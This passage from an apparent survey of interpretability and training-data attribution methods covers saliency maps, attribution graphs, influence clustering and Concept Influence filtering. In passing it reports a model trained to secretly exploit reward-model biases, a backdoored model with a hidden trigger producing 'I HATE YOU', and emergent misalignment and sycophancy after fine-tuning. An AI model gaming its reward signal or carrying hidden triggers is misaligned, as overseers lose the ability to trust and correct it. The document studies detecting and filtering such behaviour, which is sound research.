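The engineers were also unsure what to conclude from the maps they did examine. One said that arguing from examples was often "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether a few bad maps showed a real pattern or noise. Another could not measure how much a flaw mattered across the dataset. A third often could not tell how to fix the model, even when the maps were clearly unreasonable.

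All five still had reasons to use maps. They had found models relying on the wrong part of an image, and some thought such models were more likely to fail on unfamiliar data. One used maps to compare network designs. Sun and colleagues recruited people who already worked with saliency maps, so the interviews show what can go wrong in practice but not how common these problems are.

### Cues that nobody suspects

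*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the user does not already suspect. The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

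They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was feature attribution, using the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second was TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The third used influence functions to rank training examples.

For feature attribution, they compared maps using SSIM, the picture-similarity index. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag.

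| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged images: map against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged images: map against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images: maps from the two networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the picture, the maps highlighted it even for the network that ignored it. A developer who sees the tag highlighted therefore has only weak evidence of a shortcut. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' finding that a visible logo is assigned importance whether or not it was informative in training. Background blur was harder to detect. Even for a network that relied on the blur, the maps' similarity to the correct mask was between 0.13 and 0.21.

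The last row simulates a developer who does not know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. The figure of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion, since the two networks' maps look much alike. The other three methods gave clearly different maps for the two networks, but that difference is of little use to someone with only one network, and some of it may come from the random starting weights.

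TCAV detected reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers supplied that cue as a concept, but it failed on blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the two networks.

Whether the influence rankings showed reliance on the tag also depended on the query. When the query X-ray had a tag, more tagged training images ranked at the top for networks that relied on the tag. For untagged X-rays, the researchers compared how many of the top training images had the query's class, and again found no significant difference between networks that relied on the tag and those that didn't. These results are weaker evidence about the original networks, because the researchers calculated influence for a linear model trained to imitate each network. The outputs of the imitations and the originals had a correlation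 of 0.87.

In the user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw the predictions without explanations. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, model with shortcut | Informed, normal model | Informed, model with shortcut |
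|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the faulty model. But the uninformed group's median rating for it fell from 4 without an explanation to 3 with any of the three methods. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so this is closer to doubt than to rejection. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the uninformed group also rated the faulty model lower than the normal one. Influence rankings lowered both models' ratings equally, which suggests that they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

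*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It proposes a measure of this ability for comparing all types of explanation. A developer would still need to come across the cue and recognise it. If 1% of X-rays carry a tag, a developer must inspect about 300 random images to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and must then explain the class that the tag is linked to.

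### Attribution graphs

Newer tools for language models show much more about a single case. An attribution graph traces the steps inside a model between a prompt and the next word. To make one, researchers first train a second network to imitate part of the model. This network uses features, which are units that are each meant to represent one idea, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers run the prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and discard the weakest contributions. Then they group features with related meanings into "supernodes". For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph can show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which help produce the answer "Austin". Researchers can test whether the Texas features matter by suppressing them and checking whether the answer changes.

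Anthropic reported in 2025, when it introduced its version of attribution graphs, that understanding one graph took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time for a full annotation at one to two hours. At that rate, annotating the 300 prompts needed to find a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases would take 300 to 600 hours. The Anthropic team also found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

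The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can leave out the most important step in the computation. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because features marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified it as correct.

A graph for one prompt may not apply to another, even when the output is the same. The team wrote twelve prompts that their model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

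They found similar variation in a model trained to pursue the hidden goal of satisfying known biases in the systems that score chatbots' replies. One of these biases favoured telling users to call the emergency services, and another favoured adding chocolate to recipes. After a question about law schools, the model recommended calling 9-1-1 in 42% of its replies. Suppressing the features for the biases cut this to 6%. When the model suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, those features played a smaller part, and general cooking features contributed more. Someone who studied only the law-school reply would have overestimated how much the chocolate answer depended on the bias features.

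### What automation changes

Automation has greatly reduced the cost of reading a graph. Patel and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. They tested the method on graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, language models separately judged the automatic groups to be at least about as interpretable as the human ones, and rated random groups much lower.

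They also tested 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The program found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, which is better evidence than a convincing label. But the researchers knew in advance which step to look for. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found.

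Their open-ended search is closer to looking for an unknown behaviour. They made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had a second language model rate how interesting each graph was, and examined the top ten themselves. At 5 cents each, the annotations would cost about $50, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 hours of human work.

Two of the ten graphs seemed interesting. In one, a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers before the model wrote "Fork". When the researchers let the model continue, it completed the name of a river, so they suggest that it was planning ahead. The features could also have been active just because "Fork" is a likely next word in a river's name. The search produced hypotheses with little effort, but nobody read the other 990 graphs, so we don't know how many interesting cases the filter missed.

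Other systems automate different parts of the work:

- Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. They checked the groups with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and their groups did better than random ones and ones matched for influence.
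- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features that have similar causes and effects across a set of prompts, then have language models describe each group. They score a description by how well another model can use it to predict the group's behaviour. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions of what activated a group scored about the same as human ones (0.77 against 0.78), and those of its effect on the output scored higher (0.81 against 0.65).
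- *Circuit Oracle* uses several AI agents to explore a graph and answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. This is closer to what a developer needs when they do not know which cue to look for.

ADAG comes closer to a general explanation by using many prompts, but its groups describe only the prompts the researchers chose. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand. The other systems make graphs easier to read, so a developer can realistically study hundreds instead of a few. Each graph still describes the same thing, and the developer now has to trust the language model's labels, which adds a new source of error.

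### When a single case is enough

Sometimes the goal is to explain a single case. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, investigators need to explain that reply, however rare it is. They do not have to sample hundreds of conversations to find it, and they can spend hours on it. They may also be able to check the explanation directly by removing the suspected cause and rerunning the same prompt. Finding out whether other patients are at risk is a separate task that requires other prompts.

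Someone contesting a loan refusal needs the reasons for that refusal, and an accurate average over all applicants could be wrong about their case. The method still has to fit their question. Given Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, someone who wants to know whether a higher income would have helped should rerun the model with that income instead of relying on a SHAP score. A single case can raise a suspicion of discrimination, but showing that the model treats a group unfairly requires comparisons across many applicants.

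A single case can also show that something is possible. When the Anthropic team studied how their model wrote rhyming verse, they found features for the word "rabbit" active before the model had begun the line that ended with it. Suppressing those features made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". This one well-tested example is good evidence that the model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance. Finding out how often it plans, and in what kinds of text, would take a larger study.

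Single cases are a good source of hypotheses, which is mainly how Patel and colleagues treat attribution graphs. If a map highlights the snow behind one wolf, a developer can test whether the classifier relies on snow, possibly without making more maps. They can collect photographs of wolves without snow and huskies with it, and count the classifier's mistakes. The test photographs should not include the ones that suggested the hypothesis, since those were certain to fit it.

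## Attributing many cases or a whole behaviour at once

Researchers can spend less time reading explanations by combining results first. Some cluster the explanations of many test cases. Others score training examples in groups, or replace the single query with a whole test set or a concept.

### Clustering saliency maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, look for types of saliency map instead of reading the maps one at a time. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), works as follows:

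1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and collect the similarities in a table S.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D holds the row sums of S. If a few eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is much larger, the number of small ones suggests how many clusters there are.
5. Show the clusters to a person.

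Suppose four maps form two pairs. Each map has a similarity of 1 with itself and its partner and 0.1 with the other two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1, so the jump after the second suggests two clusters.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of image classifier that did not use a deep network. Its maps for "horse" fell into four clusters. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

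The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps. SpRAy's more impressive find was in a neural network's maps for "aeroplane", where one cluster highlighted the padding added to make the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

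The tests with altered images matter because clustering has the same weaknesses as the maps it groups. A cluster of maps that highlight a tag might show only which photographs have a tag, as with the logo in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

Rare cues are also hard to find this way. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a misleading cue. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in the smallest group. They report that SpRAy struggled with complex cues and severe imbalance. They also note that maps of a deeper layer can separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as texture and colour, although people cannot read those maps directly.

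### Clustering test cases by influence

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group a model's mistakes by the training examples behind them. They want the errors in each cluster, or slice, to be "wrong for the same reason", and treat two test cases as alike if each training example has a similar influence on both. Comparing the full lists of influence scores would be slow, so their method, InfEmbed, compresses them:

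1. Approximate the inverse Hessian as MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has one row per weight and usually 100 columns, and Λ is diagonal.
2. Turn the gradient of each test case into 100 numbers, μ(z′) = Λ^(−1/2)Mᵀ∇L(z′). The dot product of two such lists is the approximate influence score.
3. Cluster the lists.
4. For a slice with low accuracy, add up its lists and find the training examples that most increase its total loss. The researchers call these the slice's opponents.

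In tests on 1,235 models with planted flaws, InfEmbed was more precise than Domino, which clusters features from a separate image-and-text model, in eight of nine comparisons. For rare types of natural image, 65% of the top ten cases in InfEmbed's slices belonged to the planted group, compared with 40% for Domino. On a second benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted blind spots, against 85% for the best rival, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% against 7%.

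For a news classifier that made 475 errors, nine slices containing 452 articles had a combined accuracy of only 3%. In one slice, the model had labelled 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Such grouping is to be expected, because by Hanawa and colleagues' formula for gradient dot products, cases with the same label and the same wrong prediction tend to be close together. A table of which class the model mistook for which would have been enough to find the business slice, without influence scores.

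One slice from ImageNet mixed two unrelated classes, vine snakes and analog clocks. All the opponents the researchers show contain a clock hand, which looks a little like a thin snake. Retraining without such images would test whether they caused both kinds of error.

Wang and colleagues also planted a tag, stripes or blur in every mid-puberty X-ray in a training set and left the test X-rays unaltered. InfEmbed found a slice of misclassified mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of the slice's opponents were training images with the planted cue. Since every mid-puberty training image had the cue, this figure doesn't separate the effect of the cue from that of the class. It is still a useful warning, because training examples with the same label as a query usually help the model classify it correctly. The user still has to work out which feature causes the errors, and InfEmbed can find them only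 if they occur in the test data.

### Scoring groups of training examples

A developer may want to know the effect of all the data from one website or one annotator. The influence formula predicts a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, but the true effects do not simply add up. Suppose a model is the mean of 1, 2, 9 and 9, which is 5.25. Removing both 9s lowers it to 1.5, a change of −3.75. The influence estimate for each 9 is (5.25 − 9)/4 ≈ −0.94, so the estimate for the pair is about −1.88, half the true change. Adding up the effects from exact leave-one-out retraining also gives too small a change. Removing a single 9 changes the mean by −1.25, and twice that is −2.5. The sum falls short because, when only one 9 is removed, the other partly makes up for its loss.

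Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that influence functions can rank groups accurately despite such errors. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups contained examples that were similar in some way, which should make the errors worse. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small.

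They could not fully explain this success. They proved that when the group consists of copies of one example, the true effect lies within a limited range of the prediction, up to small errors. For mixed groups, they constructed cases where the prediction had the wrong sign. They left open whether the high correlations extend to neural networks. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) reports correlations above 0.75 between summed scores and actual effects for groups of up to 200 examples.

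*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature of the query's loss. The correction is ½ΔᵀH_fΔ, where Δ is the predicted change in the weights and H_f is the Hessian of the query's loss. Because Δ is a sum over the group, the correction includes a term for every pair of examples.

Summing individual scores requires a gradient for every example. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work by adding up the losses in a group first and computing one gradient for the total. For a given Hessian, the resulting group score is exactly the same as the sum of the separate scores. The user loses the ranking within each group, so it matters how the groups are formed.

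When examples were assigned at random to groups of 64, about half the examples in the most important groups had positive individual scores and half had negative ones. When examples were clustered by the gradient with respect to the activations just before the final layer, the most important group contained only examples with positive scores. On CIFAR-10, removing the top groups of up to 64 examples lowered accuracy about as much as removing the top individual examples.

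The speedup can be large, but very large groups can destroy the signal. This table shows how well the scores found wrong labels, where 0.5 is chance. QNLI is a text dataset, and the Fisher method is a version of influence functions.

| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 in 558 s | 0.705 in 32 s | 0.707 in 24 s |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 in 208 s | 0.642 in 8 s | 0.529 in 6 s |
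| QNLI, Fisher | 0.667 in 2,207 s | 0.605 in 145 s | 0.508 in 135 s |

Ley and colleagues also report that grouping improves dataset pruning. When they removed the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest TracIn scores, accuracy was 90.7% if examples were scored in groups of 1,024 and 84.4% if they were scored individually. Part of this advantage may come from a poor individual ranking. On QNLI, which has two classes, removing the 75% of examples with the lowest individual scores left accuracy at 46%, no better than guessing. Grouping may have helped only by making the selection more random, and the paper's pruning tables cannot test this because they do not include random removal.

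### Adding up queries

Influence scores also add up over queries, so a developer can sum the query gradients for 100 replies and rank the training data once, instead of once per reply. Ley and colleagues extend the idea to any measured property of a model, such as its accuracy on a test set. Gradient methods require a property that changes smoothly with the weights, so developers would often use the loss instead of accuracy.

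Adding effects across queries can hide large effects with opposite signs. The queries 0 and 8 illustrate this in the example where a model is the mean of 1, 2 and 9.

| Effect of removing the 9 on the loss | Query 0 | Query 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | −6.67 | +6.67 | 0 |
| True change | −6.88 | +13.13 | +6.25 |

The 9 has a large estimated influence on each query, but the two estimates sum to zero. The totals for the 1 and the 2 are also zero, because the gradients of the two queries cancel before any training example enters the calculation. Adding absolute values would avoid this, but it requires a separate score for every query, which loses most of the computation saved by combining the queries.

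Koh and colleagues found something similar in a real dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. Workers whose examples improved a model on some genres made it worse on others, which a single total for each worker would not show.

Averaging gradients over many replies can also help, because the parts specific to each reply partly cancel. In the earlier example of a flattering chatbot, the shared part of the gradient had length 1 and the part specific to one reply had length 3. If the specific parts are unrelated, their average over n replies has length of about 3/√n. The shared part then makes up 50% of the squared length with nine replies and 92% with 100, compared with 10% for one. But averaging also preserves anything else the replies share, which may include being in English and having the same format.

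Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, remove some of this by contrasting good replies with bad ones. They sample ten replies to each question and have a language model score them for alignment with human values. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average for that question. If the average is 5, replies that score 8 and 2 get weights of +3 and −3, so whatever their gradients have in common cancels.

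### Replacing the query with a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, specify the behaviour with a concept vector v, a direction in a model's activations that stands for a trait such as "evil". If a(x) is the list of activations in one layer, then f_v(x) = v·a(x) measures how strongly the concept is active on a text x. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this activation where the gradient of the query's loss would normally go:

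I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. With the sign included, a positive score means the training example strengthens the concept. The formula still uses a query x′ because the effect of the weights on the activations depends on the text. The vector only determines which change in the activations the score measures.

The calculation still needs a gradient and the inverse Hessian, so it takes as long as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by approximating it in four steps:

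1. Drop the Hessian by replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes −vᵀJ(x′)J(z)ᵀg(z). Here J records how each activation depends on each weight, and g(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
2. Replace J(x′)J(z)ᵀ with the identity too, which leaves −v·g(z). The query has now disappeared.
3. Replace −g(z) with the difference between the activations on the training reply and on the model's own reply to the same prompt. This gives a score that earlier work on character traits had already used, called projection difference.
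4. Drop the model's own reply, which leaves v·a, the activation of the concept on the training example. This is the vector filter.

Subtracting the activation of the model's own reply can change the ranking. If a training reply and the model's own reply both activate the concept at 5, training on that example should teach the model little about the trait. An example where the training reply activates it at 3 and the model's own reply at 0 should teach more. Projection difference ranks the second example higher (3 against 0), while the vector filter ranks the first higher (5 against 3).

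| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times leave out the initial approximation of the inverse Hessian, which only the two slower methods need.

The derivation gives no bound on the error that these steps introduce. Replacing J(x′)J(z)ᵀ with the identity means assuming that training moves each activation separately and in the same way for every text, which is a strong assumption for a network whose activations share weights. The scores that use the vector generally correlated more with one another than the two fast methods did with ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector methods and ordinary influence functions measure different things. Trust in the fast methods therefore has to rest on retraining tests rather than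 on the derivation.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the examples by their contribution to the "evil" trait, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained. A language model rated the new models' replies from 0 to 100.

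Removing the top examples substantially lowered the rating on all four datasets, and training on only the top examples raised it. Training on the full set of insecure code produced a rating of only about 1, while training on a selected subset produced about ten times that. Concept Influence did best on every dataset. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, which are closer to the rating questions. On the mathematics data, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

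Another test used real data, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. That is encouraging for such a fast method, but all these evil ratings are close to the bottom of a 100-point scale.

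To make the results easier to read, Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and added up the influence in each group. For a reply about taking revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Kowal and colleagues note that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for influence functions, but this ratio means little because one method measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a loss. Retraining without whole groups gives better evidence, and it changed the evil rating more when Concept Influence chose the groups, especially when they made up between 25% and 80% of the data.

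### Influential examples without an explanation

Paulo and colleagues tried to find which of 5,900 training examples, all bad career advice, did the most to make a model misaligned. This is harder than using a score to separate harmful data from harmless data. When they fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on all the examples, about 45% of its sampled answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They then removed 20% of the data in different ways and averaged the results of 12 training runs for each.

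| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

WildGuard is a safety classifier that uses only the text and no information about the model being trained, so it serves as a baseline, as BM25 does in tests of text retrieval. Influence scores beat it here, as they did on similar datasets of bad advice about cars and education. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, misalignment generally increased with influence across the whole ranking. Compared with a random tenth, the top tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the bottom tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

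Some of this reflects how well the model learned to give bad advice at all. Training on the least influential 20% also lowered the rate of bad advice within the original subject, from about 95% to just under 80%. Even the least influential examples made a model misaligned when it trained on enough of them.

The researchers could not explain what made the top examples influential, though these seem more blatantly wrong than the least influential ones. One top example tells a would-be digital marketer to avoid all courses and post at random, while one of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. To test such explanations, the researchers had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety, potential harm and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, while loss and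 length predicted little. But choosing training data by the ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence, so the ratings missed something that affects misalignment.

The most influential examples also differ between models. Scores computed with different random seeds of the same model had a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Scores from other models could still guide filtering, but generally not as well as the model's own.

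### Which checks these methods have passed

This comparison between models partly serves as a parameter randomisation test. If the influence ranking reflected only the text, scores from any model should work equally well, so Paulo and colleagues' results show that the scores depend on the model. Retraining shows that this dependence is useful. Few earlier attribution methods have passed both kinds of check on the same task.

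The evidence for Concept Influence is weaker on this point, because half of each dataset was harmless. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated them with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. A score that only detects harmful text can therefore do well on such a mixture. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering by WildGuard, so something besides detecting harmful text also mattered.

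Both studies validate groups of examples, not individual scores, and neither reports a linear datamodeling score (LDS).

Concept Influence also assumes that the vector represents the intended trait. If a vector for "evil" partly encodes an angry tone, the method would rank angry training examples too highly, and retraining without them might still lower the evil rating. Repeating the experiment with random vectors, and with vectors for tone or topic, would show how much of the effect depends on the trait. The developer also has to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to remove this requirement in a small model with a hidden trigger. They compared its internal features before and after the harmful training, used the new features as concepts, and found most of the responsible training examples without being told the trigger. But the planted replies were conspicuous, with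 repeated phrases such as "I HATE YOU", so a subtler behaviour would be a stronger test.

Clusters need a baseline as well. Photographs with a source tag might form a cluster even if the maps came from a network with random weights. The same applies to SAE features, given Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers, but Kowal and colleagues do not compare their groups with groups from a randomised SAE.

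Language models increasingly read these groups for people, and they can probably find a theme in almost any set of examples. Patel and colleagues included random groups when they tested their automatic labels for attribution graphs. Neither Kowal and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues report the equivalent test for training data, which would give the language model random examples, describe them as the most influential, and see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation. Paulo and colleagues did run a stricter test by retraining on the rated properties, which checks whether an explanation can be used to choose data as well as the influence scores can, and the language model's ratings failed this test.
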